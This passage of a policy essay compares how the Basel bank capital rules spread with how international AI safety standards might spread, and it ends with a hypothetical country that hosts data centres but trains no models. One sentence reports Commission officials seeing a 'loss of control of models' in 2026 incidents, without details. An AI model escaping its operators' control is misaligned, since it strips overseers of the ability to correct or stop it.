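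Rivalry with China is a more serious obstacle than rivalry with Japan was in 1987. Japanese banks needed New York and London, and Japan's finance ministry already wanted them to hold more capital. Chinese developers have a large market at home, and foreigners can download many of their models without anyone's permission. According to Huxiu, Chinese developers that sign EU codes might win more European business, but the Chinese government could respond by restricting exports of their most advanced model weights. Developers that don't sign face higher compliance costs and lose influence over the rules.

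In 1987 the United States wanted a common rule on bank capital and pressed other countries to accept it. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, it now resists international regulation of AI because it says this would slow innovation, and President Trump has called the idea that AI could threaten human survival a "hoax". Uuk reports that the EU supports a plan by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

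The best argument that AI safety standards could spread is that rivals can share an interest in preventing accidents, and that American and Chinese developers both want European customers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that officials in Brussels hope for a global agreement now that the American midterm elections are over. Alibaba may also be willing to answer European regulators' questions to protect its business with Siemens. But this incentive is much weaker than Japan's fear of exclusion in 1987.

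### Earlier comparisons of Basel and AI

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects lessons for AI from existing international institutions. In one chapter, Christina Skinner finds that the Basel Committee and similar bodies coordinate ideas fairly well, even though they cannot enforce their standards. But she notes that the officials who write the rules do not answer to legislatures, and that outsiders can rarely find out who sits in the working groups. Special interests can therefore gain influence more easily, and the stricter a standard is, the more likely people are to question its legitimacy.

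Skinner also observes that the Financial Action Task Force has had more trouble securing compliance than the Basel Committee. One reason is that many more countries have money laundering than have large international banks. Only a few countries have companies that train frontier AI models, much as only a few have the largest banks, but AI misuse is more like money laundering because people can misuse a downloaded model anywhere.

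Drawing on the collection, Microsoft recommends asking what international bodies need to do for AI instead of which existing body to copy. It also argues for rules that are compatible across borders, which would lower its own costs as an international seller of AI. Its advice about international bodies is still sensible, because the Basel Committee's way of drafting rules could be useful for AI even if its ways of spreading them are not.

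According to a more sceptical comparison from 2023, bank supervisors took years to reach a consensus, even though they had seen banks fail and agreed on what a banking crisis was. There was no similar consensus on AI, which also had malicious users, who have no close counterpart in the work on bank capital. The comparison concluded that a push for a Basel-like AI standard was premature and less likely to succeed without several smaller accidents as a warning. In the meantime, voluntary standards could help build up the necessary staff and contacts.

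The break-ins of 2026 may be warnings of this kind, as the bank failures of 1974 were. The European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss incidents in which Commission officials saw a "loss of control of models".

### A country that hosts data centres but trains no models

In a hypothetical middle-income country, foreign cloud companies run large data centres with American chips. Banks and ministries pay for American models, and smaller companies download Chinese ones, but nobody there trains a frontier model. In this scenario, the United States, the EU and several allies agree on a standard that requires outside testing before release, incident reports, a way to shut models down, and audits. They also encourage other countries to secure their data centres. The table gives the country's likely response, inferred from how non-members treated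 the Basel rules.

| Rule | Main pressure to adopt | Likely response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and audits for frontier developers | A text that is easy to copy, and a wish to look modern | Adopts it on paper | Almost none while nobody trains models there |
| Security and customer checks at data centres | Fear of losing chips and investment | Adopts and enforces it | Developers find it harder to avoid other countries' rules by training there |
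| Incident reports from data centres and large users | Requests from countries that want early warning | Adopts a simple version | Faster warnings, if officials can interpret the reports |
| Checks on banks' AI suppliers | Contact with other financial regulators | Adopts it for large banks | Better-protected banks, and some pressure on developers |
| Limits on downloaded models | Very little, and local companies would object | Does not adopt it | Companies and criminals keep using them |

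The data centre rule would probably change the most. The supplier could inspect the buildings and withhold the next shipment of chips if the owner broke the rules, so complying only on paper would not be enough. Current AI laws offer little text on data centres to copy. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made operators of large computing clusters check their customers, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS finds that the AI Act and the later laws of California and New York put their duties on the companies that develop models. The country has data centres but no such companies, so it would have to write its own data centre rules.

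The pressure would also depend on who supplied the chips. If the country could buy enough of them from China, it could refuse the American conditions and still build its data centres.

The law on frontier developers might become useful if a company later started training models there. Officials could apply it without waiting for parliament to pass a new one, provided they had staff who could judge the company's tests. South Korea's compliance with Basel I was cosmetic at first but gradually became more substantive, which offers some encouragement.
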